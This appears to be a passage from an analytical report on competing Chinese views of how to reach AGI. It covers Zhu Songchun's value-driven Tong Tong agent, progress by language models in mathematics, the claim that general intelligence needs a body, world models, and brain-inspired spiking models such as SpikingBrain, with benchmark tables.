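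The two accounts differ most clearly on dangers that nobody has listed. Peng and colleagues give examples such as a crying baby on the floor, a hundred-dollar bill lying near spilled coffee, and a small child who asks for sharp scissors. If a model handled such cases well from a general instruction, that would be evidence against Zhu's account, although he could reply that the model still needed an instruction.

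### Tong Tong as evidence

Zhu's institute, BIGAI, built its simulated child, Tong Tong, to show that an agent driven by values is possible. *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) reports that BIGAI trains the character with its own operating system and programming language. At an exhibition in early 2024, Tong Tong straightened a crooked picture frame and cleaned up spills without being told to, according to DailyAI's *Chinese researchers unveil a robot toddler named "Tong Tong"* (2024). Since then BIGAI has given it a younger brother and harder social tasks. In one task, it had to go back and forth between people in a simulated town to find out who was responsible for something, according to Zhu's remarks in Geopolitechs.

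If these demonstrations are typical, Tong Tong does roughly what the cup test requires. The demonstrations show that a designed value system can produce unprompted action in a simulated home, but they leave open whether a language model could do the same and whether Tong Tong would cope in a home its designers had not built.

The claims about Tong Tong's age level are hard to reconcile. In March 2024 Zhu said that it had the complete "neural and value system" of a child of three or four, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024). A year later Global Times (2025) put version 2.0 at five to six and the previous year's version at only two to three. The abstract of Zhu's 2025 conference talk puts Tong Tong at three to four, although he may have written it before the new version was ready. *World's First General AI Robot Expected to Reach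 Age-6 Level by Year-End* (Yin, Lu and Li, 2025) reports that the researchers expected Tong Tong to match a six-year-old fully by the end of 2025. In July 2026, four months after BIGAI presented version 3.0, Xiaojing still gave the level as five to six, based on the team's own evaluation and only for some abilities.

That evaluation is BIGAI's Tong Test. South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reports that it has nearly 100 specialised tasks and more than 50 general ones. The tasks cover vision, language, cognition, movement, learning and values. Basing such a test on the milestones of child development is sensible, but the institute that designed it also defined AGI and built the system being tested. Ben Goertzel, an American AGI researcher, says in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that tests of this kind are useful to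 experiment with but not definitive measurements.

BIGAI has also tested language models on chores in a simulated home. The five highest-scoring models in its *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* all date from 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with an average score of only 24.5.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting gifts | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Counting objects | 48.0 | 36.0 |
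| Setting tables | 26.7 | 28.7 |
| Tidying up rooms | 22.8 | 16.0 |
| Preparing baggage | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Building blocks | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Jigsaw puzzle | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Understanding buttons | 3.3 | 3.3 |

These are poor results for systems that some people were already calling nearly general, but they don't fit Zhu's diagnosis very well. He told the 2026 conference that social intelligence, which includes reading intentions and hints, was the last barrier to AGI and that every large model scored zero on it. In his own institute's table, the models did best on choosing gifts, the most social of the eight tasks, and worst on buttons and jigsaws. On this evidence, their biggest weakness is spatial. The gift results don't prove that the models have social intelligence, since choosing a gift may depend mostly on knowledge that is easy to find in text.

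*TongSIM* (2025), which introduces a BIGAI simulator with 115 indoor scenes, reports that agents based on language models are weak at long-term planning, spatial reasoning and following social norms. Agents trained by reinforcement learning have the same weaknesses, so the cause may not be specific to language models.

Tong Tong is not among BIGAI's five, and there seems to be no independent comparison of it and a current language model on the same tasks. It is therefore hard to count Tong Tong as evidence that Zhu's approach is ahead.

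### Mathematics, from 2023 to 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest test of Zhu's argument. Hannas and colleagues quote him as saying that language models "cannot lead to" AGI, partly because they lack causal and mathematical reasoning. He and his co-authors had good evidence for the claim about mathematics when they wrote *Brain in a Vat*. GPT-4 got only about 40% right on the hardest level of a standard set of competition problems, even when researchers helped it with prompts and tools.

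They also gave GPT-4 a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to find every function f, from positive numbers to positive numbers, such that each x has exactly one partner y for which x·f(y) + y·f(x) ≤ 2. GPT-4 gave the right answer, f(x) = 1/x, but its proof was wrong because it relied on the resemblance between two equations to conclude that every number must be its own partner.

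The assertion is true, but it needs an argument. Suppose the only partner of x is a different number y. Then x is not its own partner, so 2x·f(x) > 2, which means f(x) > 1/x. The same reasoning gives f(y) > 1/y. Therefore x·f(y) + y·f(x) is greater than x/y + y/x, which is never less than 2. This contradicts the assumption that y is a partner of x. GPT-4 had produced something that resembled a proof but left out this essential step, as one would expect from a machine that only matches patterns.

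In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu had announced perfect scores for their AI systems at that year's Olympiad. Only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV.

Harder results followed in the autumn. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Lean, a program that checks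 every step of a proof, verified the disproof. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts, who announced the news in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, considers the conjecture one of the two big open problems in her field.

Ma and colleagues attributed GPT-4's good exam results to cramming. It did well in history and geography, where memorising helps, and badly in mathematics and physics. But cramming can't explain a model solving an open problem, because there is no answer to memorise. So the claim that large models lack mathematical reasoning is no longer true.

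This also weakens the argument about architecture. OpenAI's model is probably still basically a transformer trained to predict text and then trained further by reinforcement learning. If so, the design never ruled out mathematical reasoning, and Zhu mistook an ability that models lacked at the time for one they could not have. He may have made the same mistake about causal reasoning, for which *Brain in a Vat* relied on similar tests of similar models. The mathematical results don't settle that question directly, because a proof is not a causal explanation. But an agent that repairs software has to work out which line causes a fault, change it and see whether the fault goes away, which is at least one kind of causal reasoning.

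Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and another critic of language models, offers a way to accept the new results and keep the objection. He said in Seoul in October 2026 that the models do well at mathematics and programming because those fields consist of predictable sequences, while most of the real world is far less predictable, according to ITHome's *"AI教父"杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). "Predictable" seems the wrong word for a proof that had eluded specialists for decades. A more convincing explanation is that a computer can check a proof or a program, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal, while nothing similar can check whether someone has comforted a child well. That would explain the uneven progress but would not show that progress elsewhere is impossible.

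### Goals, values and social understanding

Zhu's claim about self-set goals has held up better. A chatbot waits for a prompt, and even an agent that plans hundreds of steps usually starts from a goal that a person gave it. This is partly because of how companies choose to sell the models. A short program could show a model a picture of the room every minute and ask whether anything needed doing, and the model would be looking for tasks. Zhu could object that the goal still came from the person who wrote the program, but BIGAI's engineers also wrote the value functions that make Tong Tong tidy up. If values from a designer count as Tong Tong's own, it is not obvious why values from training should not count as a language model's own.

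Peng and colleagues come close to conceding this. They write that a value system can be explicit, implicit or a mixture, and that a system can acquire implicit values by learning from people's preferences. Developers already train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. By this definition such a model has a V of some kind, though whether it is stable or any good remains in dispute.

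Hannas and colleagues argue that "good" and "bad" are just more words to predict for a language model, and they cite a study in which a model gave different judgments on the same ethical dilemma in different languages. This is a problem for anyone who wants a dependable value system. Zhu thinks explicit values would also make AI easier to trust, because people trust each other for their values as well as their abilities. Hannas and colleagues add that the idea suits China's leaders, who would like AI to stay within the Party's values. An explicit value system would be easier to inspect than one spread across a trillion parameters, which matters for safety and control but doesn't show that a system needs explicit values to be general.

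Much of the older evidence on social understanding is out of date. *Brain in a Vat* reproduces a puzzle in which Natalie puts a ring in box A and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT said Natalie would look in box A, apparently because it matched the story to the well-known version in which she leaves and misses the move. Hannas and colleagues note that models improved on tests of this kind between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so scale helped. But understanding a short story about Natalie is much easier than living among people for months, remembering who promised what, and noticing when someone says yes but means no. Zhu's claim is about this harder kind of understanding, and neither the gift-choosing scores nor the mathematical results provide much evidence about it.

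### Whether usefulness is evidence of generality

Most of Zhu's Chinese opponents do not hold the view he attacks in his speech, that AGI will emerge by itself once models, data and computing power are large enough. According to Xiaojing, the leading Chinese companies usually regard the large model as the most efficient tool available now, not as the end point of AGI, and think it would be foolish to give up what they have built around it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic see much room for progress in better architectures, more reasoning and the combination of text with other media. Like Zhu, they plan to improve the architecture, but they want to change the transformer gradually, while he wants to start from C, U and V.

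Zhu answers that language models can be useful without being general. He grants that they help with conversation, writing and code, but says a model that can talk and call a few tools is still very far from an agent that understands the world, forms its own goals and completes open-ended tasks. He divides AGI research into five levels, from philosophy and mathematics down to algorithms and execution, and thinks most of the industry's innovation is at the bottom two.

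Zhu is right that revenue proves nothing about generality, since a calculator is useful too. But usefulness across very many different tasks is evidence of generality. The MiniMax executive who spoke at the Shanghai Forum said today's AI is "general" because one unchanged model serves every customer, in more than 200 languages and in both office and creative work. That breadth is a large part of what most people mean by general intelligence. Zhu can deny that it is enough only by insisting that AGI must also set its own goals and have inner values, as his definition requires. Someone who wants AGI to do most intellectual work, and is happy to tell it what to work on, has little reason to accept those requirements.

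His own approach has not yet achieved either kind of success. Xiaojing notes that Tong Tong has not become a working business. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary that promotes the CUV framework, describes an incubator that BIGAI helped set up in Shanghai for companies of the "post-language-model era". One company the commentary cites is Infiniflow, whose main product, RAGFlow, relies on language models to read the documents it finds.

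## The argument that general intelligence needs a body

Zhu's simulated child has a kind of body, since it moves around an apartment and cleans up spills, but he bases his argument on the child's architecture and values. Other Chinese researchers think language models fall short because they lack a body. They work on embodied AI (具身智能), in which a system senses and acts through a body and learns from the results.

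People who connect AGI with bodies can mean different things. Some think a machine can't understand the world without acting in it, so no amount of text will be enough. Some think a body is a good source of training data, which will matter more as developers run short of text. Others mean only that people will want a finished AGI to do physical work, which implies nothing about how to build it. Only the claim about understanding is incompatible with Liang Wenfeng's plan to leave robots until late.

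### Learning by acting

Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *China's Embodied AI*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), take their definition from the researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He. An embodied system perceives and acts through a physical body, and its intelligent behaviour comes from the interaction between the system and its surroundings. A robot learning to pick up a paper cup might go through these steps:

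1. A camera and sensors in the joints and fingers record where the cup and the hand are.
2. The robot's policy, a network that turns sensor readings into movements, selects an action, such as closing the fingers firmly.
3. The sensors record the result, which is a crushed cup.
4. The training procedure adjusts the policy so that a firm grip becomes less probable in similar situations, and the robot tries again.

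Training a robot this way is reinforcement learning, with a kitchen in place of a programming environment. The best argument for giving an AI system a body is that it lets the system run experiments. A model trained only on text can learn only from what people chose to write down, and hardly anyone writes down how hard they squeeze a cup. A robot can squeeze one cup gently and another hard to find out what causes damage.

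Many robots learn by imitating people. The Shanghai company AgiBot has a data factory where people control more than 100 robots to record training data. Developers use such recordings to train a policy to imitate the operators, much as they train a language model to continue a text. The robot's body helps produce the data, but the network learns from a fixed collection rather than by its own trial and error.

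Hannas and colleagues note that Chinese researchers use "embodiment" for virtual systems as well as physical ones, and Beijing's Haidian district defines it as real-time interaction with physical or virtual environments. By that definition, a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is close to being embodied. The broad definition makes the claim that AGI needs a body easier to defend, but it also makes the claim a much weaker objection to language models, because developers already train them through this kind of interaction.

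### Who makes which claim

The strongest statement that Hannas and colleagues quote comes from Wang Yequan, of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), and Sun Aixin, who works in Singapore. They write that embodied AI is either an essential path to AGI, because the body is indispensable to cognition, or part of what AGI means. Evidence could refute the first claim but not the second, which is a definition. Under that definition, an AI that outdid every scientist would not count as AGI unless it could also do physical tasks such as carrying a box.

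Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, said in August 2023 that AGI will need embodied entities that interact with the physical world. A month earlier, Lu and Wang had called the lack of such interaction a "bottleneck on the path to AGI". Zhang Bo, a veteran AI researcher at Tsinghua, argues that human intelligence depends on learning through contact with the physical world, and that embodied intelligence will advance AI to AGI. His premise is about people, so he would need a further argument to show that machines must learn the same way.

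Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, focuses more on data. He expects future models to interact continuously with the real world, collect new data and feedback, and eventually surpass people. He Han, who runs Tianyu Digital Technology, says in *Deciphering the shift from conversational to embodied AI* (Tao, 2025) that most large models learn from two-dimensional data, in which he includes text, images and video, while factories are three-dimensional. The image on a person's retina is also flat, so this is less of a limitation than it sounds.

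Wang Xiaogang, chairman of ACE Robotics, considers physical experience essential, but his proposal would let robots get it from human bodies instead of their own. He said in December 2025 that robots would never understand the physical world by reading articles or looking at pictures, according to Zhang (2026) on the business site TMTPost. He wants them to learn from the way people interact with their surroundings.

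Chen Tianshi, chief executive of the chip designer Cambricon, compares embodied AI to a brain in the cloud that grows arms, legs and hands. The neuroscientist Pu Muming says that a language model is only software and can truly interact with its environment only as part of a physical system, but he also says it can serve as the robot's brain. Neither claims that the brain needs the body to become intelligent.

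An investor pointed out to Liang that people have had language for only about a hundred thousand years, after billions of years of evolution, and asked whether AI would also have to enter the physical world in the end. In the version published by The Low Down, Liang agreed that it would. His reason was that people's everyday needs are physical, and he said nothing about a body improving the model's understanding.

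It is less clear whether Zhang Yaqin, dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, thinks general intelligence needs a body. He criticises language models for failing to "truly understand the physical world", but proposes to combine them with first principles, models of real systems and knowledge graphs, none of which requires a body. In *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026), he mostly discusses where people will use AI. He expects self-driving cars to come first, and thinks household robots face substantial hurdles because homes are complicated.

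Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has called embodied intelligence "the only way for the sustainable development of artificial intelligence". His claim is about the future of the field rather than what a machine needs in order to understand anything, and he may have been thinking of industry as much as AGI.

### What CSET's study found

A separate CSET commentary names Zhang Yaqin and Tan among the scientists who believe embodied AI is the most likely route to an early form of AGI. Their statements in the CSET study don't go that far. The study describes individual scientists' views more cautiously, but it also concludes that a "chorus" of China's top AI scientists considers embodiment the best and perhaps the only way to AGI.

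Hannas and colleagues used public sources to compile a timeline of policy announcements from May 2023 to October 2025, statements by prominent scientists, a survey of research centres in nine cities, and a count of academic papers. The timeline shows embodied AI moving from one item in a Beijing city notice to the premier's work report of March 2025. This is good evidence that officials take the field seriously, and they have also funded it. The scientists' statements are weaker evidence of a consensus, because the authors present them as a sample and don't say how many scientists disagree.

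The count covers papers by authors at Chinese institutions from January 2022 to September 2025, drawn from CSET's own collection of research and CNKI, a large Chinese database. Output began to rise steadily in the second quarter of 2023 and peaked two years later. Tsinghua came first with 43 papers and Peking University second with 26. The figures for the top twelve institutions add up to only 199, which is very few for almost four years, so the search probably missed a lot of robotics research. The count may also partly reflect how fashionable the word "embodied" has become. The study links a brief rise in early 2023 to the opening of new centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but its own timeline dates the Beijing centre to November of that year.

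The study relies most on inference when it uses these announcements to judge what China intends. A few documents mention AGI. A standards guide from October 2024 lists AGI as the last stage in the development of embodied intelligence, and a national conference in March 2025 called embodiment an important technical path to it. But the city of Beijing's action plan for 2025 to 2027 calls for some 10,000 robots, better sensors and chips, and an industrial cluster worth 100 billion yuan. A city government could want all of those things without a view on AGI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a similar leap when it writes that Beijing "believes" true AI dominance will come from systems that operate in the physical world.

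Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much of this research will speed up AGI and how much will just produce more capable robots, and that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI.

### Language models inside robots

The two routes also overlap more in practice than they do in the debate, because many robots now contain a language model. The most direct way to combine them is a vision-language-action model. Developers start with a network already trained on text and images. They divide the camera's picture into small patches and convert each patch into numbers that the network can process alongside an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink". They then train the network on recordings of robots, so that it outputs a movement instead of a sentence.

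In one common design, movements are tokens, like words. Suppose the robot's hand can move up to 5 centimetres in either direction at each step. Developers can divide that range into 256 slots, each about 0.4 millimetres wide, and the network predicts the slot's number as it would predict the next word. The robot moves, the camera takes another picture, and the network predicts again.

Starting with a language model helps because it already contains some information about what a sink is and why a cup might belong there. Teaching it this from robot recordings would be very slow. These systems get their skill from the body, but much of their general knowledge comes from text and pictures.

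Chinese policy has encouraged combining large models with robots since November 2023, when the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large models. Some developers pair this brain with a "cerebellum", a separate system that controls movement. UBTECH, a robot maker in Shenzhen, coordinates its humanoids through a network that partly uses DeepSeek-R1, so DeepSeek's work is already in robots even though Liang wants to leave them until late. A centre in Chengdu instead uses several small models because they can run on the robot itself, while a single large vision-language-action model needs a lot of cloud computing.

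Two robotics executives think vision-language-action models have serious limits, but they disagree about why. Wang Xiaogang blames the data, which comes from the internet and from the robots themselves, and doubts that it can give machines general, transferable intelligence. Wang Xingxing, chief executive of the robot maker Unitree, thinks the industry pays too much attention to data and too little to models, according to Geopolitechs' *Current Robot's Embodied AI Remain Inadequate* (2025). He says today's hardware is good enough and the AI is holding robots back.

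### Whether understanding requires a body

The mathematical results of 2026 are hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can understand without a body. OpenAI's model settled an open problem without ever handling an object, so it had whatever understanding that required. Critics can reply that this is not real understanding, but then "understanding" has little to do with what a system can do, and the claim is no longer a prediction about AGI.

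There is more support for a narrower claim, that understanding physical space requires physical experience. In BIGAI's simulated home, the best language models of 2025 did worst on tasks involving building blocks, jigsaws and buttons. Hannas and colleagues also list time and space among language models' weaknesses, though their list includes limited reasoning, a criticism that has held up less well. But poor scores don't show that physical experience is needed to improve them, since video or practice in a simulator might help a model's spatial understanding as much as using a real robot arm.

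The investor's point about evolution also supports the narrower claim. If evolution needed billions of years to produce animals that move well and comparatively little time to add language, movement is probably the harder problem. That would help explain why AI can prove theorems but still struggles to tidy a room. It doesn't follow that machines have to learn movement before language. They learned advanced mathematics before they could move well, probably because they could start from what people had written.

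AGI does not seem to need a body if the term means AI that can do most intellectual work. If AGI is also expected to cook and look after the elderly, it will eventually need one, but Liang already accepts that.

### How well robots generalise, and how much data they have

A robot is general to the extent that it can do things its trainers never showed it. He Han says a robot that has learned to grasp a cup can probably grasp a water bottle without new programming. That would be a real improvement on an industrial arm that engineers program for each job, but it would show only limited generality, because a bottle is not very different from a cup.

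In March 2025 AgiBot announced GO-1, which it called China's first universal embodied foundation model. It has also released a dataset called AgiBot World. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes more than a million recordings of 217 tasks. Policies trained on this data performed 30% better on average than policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, an earlier international collection, and they did better in both familiar and unfamiliar settings. GO-1 succeeded in over 60% of attempts at complex tasks.

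AgiBot ran these tests itself, and coping with an unfamiliar setting is easier than doing a new kind of task. A success rate a little above 60% would be far too low for a robot that handles household dishes. But the gain from better data is encouraging, and is roughly what believers in scaling would expect. In June 2026 Zhang Yaqin still thought physical AI was about five years from a breakthrough like ChatGPT's.

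Developers have far less data for training robots than for training language models. In a talk published by the Milken Institute (2026), a speaker describes internet text as a gift that language-model developers received and robot developers did not. A national robot centre in Beijing released a standardised dataset of an initial 100,000 entries in January 2025, and its counterpart in Shanghai aimed to collect 10 million by the end of that year. If each entry lasted half a minute, 10 million would come to about 83,000 hours. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which would take more than a billion hours to read aloud at an ordinary speaking pace.

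Hours are a crude measure, because a video shows far more detail than a sentence describes. But much of that detail is repetitive, and a thousand recordings of people folding shirts in one room teach a robot little about kitchens. Hannas and colleagues list access to almost unlimited data as a theoretical advantage of embodied AI, but collecting that data means paying for robots, operators and breakages. For now, robots are a promising source of data that text doesn't contain, but they produce too little to replace text.

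### The dispute over world models

One way around the shortage is to let a robot practise in a world that a computer predicts. A world model takes the current state of an environment and a possible action, and predicts the state that will follow:

ŝ_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)

Here s_t is the current state, a_t is the action and ŝ_{t+1} is the predicted next state. If the cup is near the edge of the table and the action is a push, a good model predicts that the cup will fall. During training, developers compare the prediction with what happens and adjust the model to reduce the difference. A robot can then try out several actions inside the model without breaking anything, and carry out only the best one.

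BAAI is one of the main Chinese supporters of this approach. In its technology outlook for 2026, it said the focus of AI was moving from larger models to systems that can model causality, space and time (Zhang, 2026). In June it presented Physis-v0.1, which it calls the world's first general world foundation model (CGTN, 2026).

World models can also generate training data. WorldArena, a benchmark from Tsinghua, Princeton and other universities, has a contest that tests whether a model's synthetic data improves robot training. This test is sensible because a video can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. WoW, a Beijing model, came first, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Embodied World Model for Humanoid Robots Tops Industrial Data Engine Leaderboard*.

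Liang's dismissal of world models is narrower than some accounts suggest. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that he considers them "irrelevant" to higher levels of intelligence. Shorter versions of his remarks probably disagree because he addressed the subject twice. In the full transcript published by Gelonghui, he first dismisses world models briefly, but when asked about this later in the meeting, he says he was talking about the present stage and that DeepSeek's roadmap is not the only possible one.

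He says the most important job now is to get the training right and then to solve continual learning, neither of which needs a world model. Even leaving out images and sound, he argues, would only reduce the range of tasks a model could do, and would not invalidate the learning algorithm. He also complains that "world model" is a vague term because people can apply it to many different things.

This is a reasonable way for a company with few chips to set priorities, but it assumes that one can work out how a machine should learn before deciding what it should learn about. BAAI's supporters could answer that learning to predict physical events teaches a model about causes, which would help it reason about other subjects too. If so, a model trained on both text and video should do better on problems with no physical content than one trained on text alone with the same computing power.

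Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* describes a study in *Nature* which found that BAAI's Emu3 could interpret and generate several kinds of media about as well as specialised models, and that the method extended to controlling robots. This shows that one network can do all these jobs, but doesn't yet show that learning from images made it better at reasoning. Emu3 also predicts the next token, as a language model does, so if BAAI succeeds this way, its world models will extend the method that Liang is already scaling.

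## The argument that AGI should copy the brain

Researchers in brain-inspired AI (类脑智能) build networks whose units, connections or learning rules imitate the brain's. Zhu Songchun wants AI to have a mind organised like a child's, and supporters of embodied AI want it to learn from the kind of experience a child has, but neither plan requires anything like brain cells.

Supporters of this argument disagree about how much of the brain AGI has to copy. Some make the strong claim that only a system with the brain's structure can be truly intelligent. Others make the weaker claim that the brain contains useful and efficient mechanisms that engineers could use. The strong claim has very little experimental support, while the weaker one has some, although less than the publicity for China's SpikingBrain models suggests.

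### The strong claim and the weak claim

Zeng Yi, who thinks that only AI that mirrors the brain can be truly meaningful and beneficial, comes closest to the strong claim. Taken literally, his view is about which AI is worth having, and it doesn't rule out that AI unlike the brain could outperform every scientist. But Hannas and colleagues report that his team is building a general AI platform out of spiking neural networks, so he probably also thinks that copying the brain is the way to reach general intelligence. Shi Luping of Tsinghua University went further in 2020 and equated AGI with "brain-like" AI (*一场科技成果发布会背后的三点启示*, 2020), a definition that no experiment could refute.

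Even Zeng does not copy the whole brain. *BrainCog* (Zeng, 2022) describes a software platform that supplies spiking neurons, learning rules and brain areas as building blocks, and calls spiking networks an "appropriate level of abstraction". Choosing a level of abstraction means treating some features of the brain as unimportant. Defenders of the strong claim therefore need to explain which features are essential and why no other mechanism could replace them.

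The usual reason for copying the brain is that it is the only general intelligence we know of. Chen quotes Li Guoqi, a leader of the SpikingBrain team, giving this reason in September 2025 in *首款类脑脉冲大模型“瞬悉1.0”团队科学家接受《环球时报》专访*. This is a good reason to study the brain, but it doesn't support the strong claim that the brain's mechanisms are necessary for general intelligence. It shows only that they are enough.

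Pu Muming and Xu Bo, who directs the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, have made the weak claim for a decade. Poo, Xu and Tan (2016) (Poo is another spelling of Pu) argued that brain science could help engineers escape the limits of conventional computer architecture. Pu and Xu have since pointed out that artificial networks grow by adding neurons, layers and connections, while the brain has many types of neuron, selective wiring and specialised modules. In *脑科学与类脑人工智能*, the abstract of a talk, Pu lists five features that AI could borrow:

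- more varied neurons
- selective feedback and sideways connections
- wiring that changes with activity
- ways of consolidating and erasing memories
- a modular structure

A language model could in principle have all five. Tang Jie, who builds language models at Zhipu, also thinks studying the brain may help people reach AGI, even if AGI ends up working differently from the brain.

### How a spiking neuron works

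An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. If inputs of 0.5 and 0.2 have weights of 0.8 and 1, the total is 0.6. A common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the neuron passes on 0.6.

A spiking neuron instead builds up charge over time and sends a pulse, or spike, when the charge reaches a threshold. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the equation for the most common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. If the charge resets to zero after each spike, it is:

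v_{t+1} = λ(1 − s_t)v_t + x_{t+1}, where s_t = 1 if v_t ≥ V_th, and otherwise s_t = 0

Here v is the charge, x is the new input, V_th is the threshold and λ is the share of the charge that remains after leakage. The term (1 − s_t) sets the old charge to zero if the neuron has just fired. Suppose the threshold is 1, half the charge leaks away at each step, and the input is always 0.6.

| Step | Charge left over | New input | Charge | Spike? |
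|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | No |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.6 | 1.05 | Yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No |

This neuron fires every third step. With a steady input of 0.4, its charge would rise towards 0.8 and it would never fire.

All spikes are the same size, so a neuron conveys information through when and how often it fires. This can save energy on chips designed for it, which are called neuromorphic. Each spike counts as 1, so the chip can add the weight without multiplying, and circuits that receive no spike can stay idle.

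### Backpropagation and local learning

The algorithm that adjusts a language model's weights during training is called backpropagation. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the prediction to find how much each weight contributed, and changes each weight accordingly:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w

L is the loss, w is a weight and η sets the size of the adjustment. A real synapse, the junction between two neurons, has no known way to receive such precise information about an error at the far end of the network. Spikes also make the calculation difficult, because a small change in a weight usually has no effect and occasionally adds a whole spike.

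A local learning rule uses only what is happening at the connection itself. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection gets stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weaker if it fires just after. A simple version is:

Δw = ±A·e^(−Δt/τ)

The sign is plus if the sender fires first and minus if it fires second. Δt is the gap between the two spikes. If A is 0.1 and τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the weight by about 0.06, and a gap of 60 milliseconds changes it by about 0.005. Pu helped establish this rule in experiments on rat neurons that he and Bi Guoqiang published in 1998.

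Pu and Xu think rules such as spike timing could improve on backpropagation, which needs a lot of computing power. They also mention biological rules that control how long a change in a connection lasts. CAS Institute of Automation (2017) reports an earlier version of Pu's argument, in which he contrasted the brain's rewiring over decades with the static structure of AI. Rewiring is the most promising part of the weak claim, because copying it might help with continual learning, the step on Liang Wenfeng's staircase that still lacks a good method.

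A learning rule based on spike timing alone can't adjust connections according to whether the network's answer was right, whereas backpropagation calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error. The brain must solve this problem somehow, perhaps with chemicals such as dopamine that signal reward, but researchers have not turned its solution into a method that trains large networks as well as backpropagation does.

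### What SpikingBrain takes from the brain

The strongest recent test comes from Xu's institute, which released the first SpikingBrain models in September 2025. Xinhua's *China unveils brain-inspired AI for next-gen efficient computing* (2025) presented them as a break from models like ChatGPT. In fact, the researchers started with an ordinary language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and converted it:

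1. An ordinary transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. The researchers made some layers look back only about 4,000 tokens and others keep a running summary of fixed size.
2. To make a larger second model, they copied parts of the network into 16 "experts", of which each token uses one, along with another expert that all tokens share. That model has 76 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, while the smaller one has 7 billion.
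3. They trained both models on about 150 billion more tokens, using hundreds of C550 chips from the Chinese company MetaX.
4. They converted the numbers that pass between layers into spike counts.

For the last step, Pan and colleagues removed the leak from the neuron described above because it made training complicated and unstable. Their method divides each number by a threshold, which depends on the typical size of the signals, and rounds the result. If the threshold is 0.25, a value of 0.8 becomes three spikes. On an ordinary chip this is only rounding, though a neuromorphic chip could process the spikes one by one. The researchers also trained the models by backpropagation, so SpikingBrain isn't a test of the learning rules that Pu and Xu recommend.

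SpikingBrain is still mostly a language model. It predicts the next token and starts with weights from Qwen, which was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Pan and colleagues say their method needs only about 2% of the data normally used to train such a model from scratch, but that figure is for converting a model that has already been trained, so it isn't evidence that brain-like networks learn from less text.

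*SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversion that needed less computing. The team turned Qwen3-4B into a model with 5 billion parameters using 14 billion tokens of continued training, followed by fine-tuning on examples. Training this model and a companion model for images took fewer than 7,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, or about nine days on 32 of them.

| Test | SpikingBrain model | Score | Ordinary model | Score |
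|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0, 7B | 65.8 | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 1.0, 76B | 73.6 | Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 2.0, 5B | 69.0 | Qwen3-4B | 73.1 |
| Varied hard reasoning (BBH) | 2.0, 5B | 65.9 | Qwen3-4B | 62.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2.0, 5B | 81.2 | Qwen3-4B | 85.2 |
| Finding facts in long texts (RULER) | 2.0, 5B | 50.9 | Qwen3-4B | 62.3 |
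| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 2.0, 5B, reasoning versions | 33.3 to 46.7 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 76.7 |

(Qwen2.5-7B has two scores because the researchers tested it twice, with different software.) The conversion preserves most of the original model's ability, but the new models usually score lower. Even the 76-billion-parameter model scores slightly lower than the much smaller model it came from. The version 1.0 scores were measured before the switch to spikes, which lowered performance by about another 2%. In version 2.0, the switch lowered performance by only 0.69%.

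The gains in speed come from changes to how the model looks back over a text, and would exist without any spikes. With an input of 1 million tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model produced its first token 26.5 times as fast as Qwen. The better-known hundredfold gain at 4 million tokens is an extrapolation, because the team could not run Qwen at that length. Xinhua said that the system was trained and run entirely on Chinese chips, but the researchers measured the 26.5-fold gain on Nvidia H100s. On MetaX chips, with 128,000 tokens, the advantage was 1.4 to 2.8 times, depending on the software.

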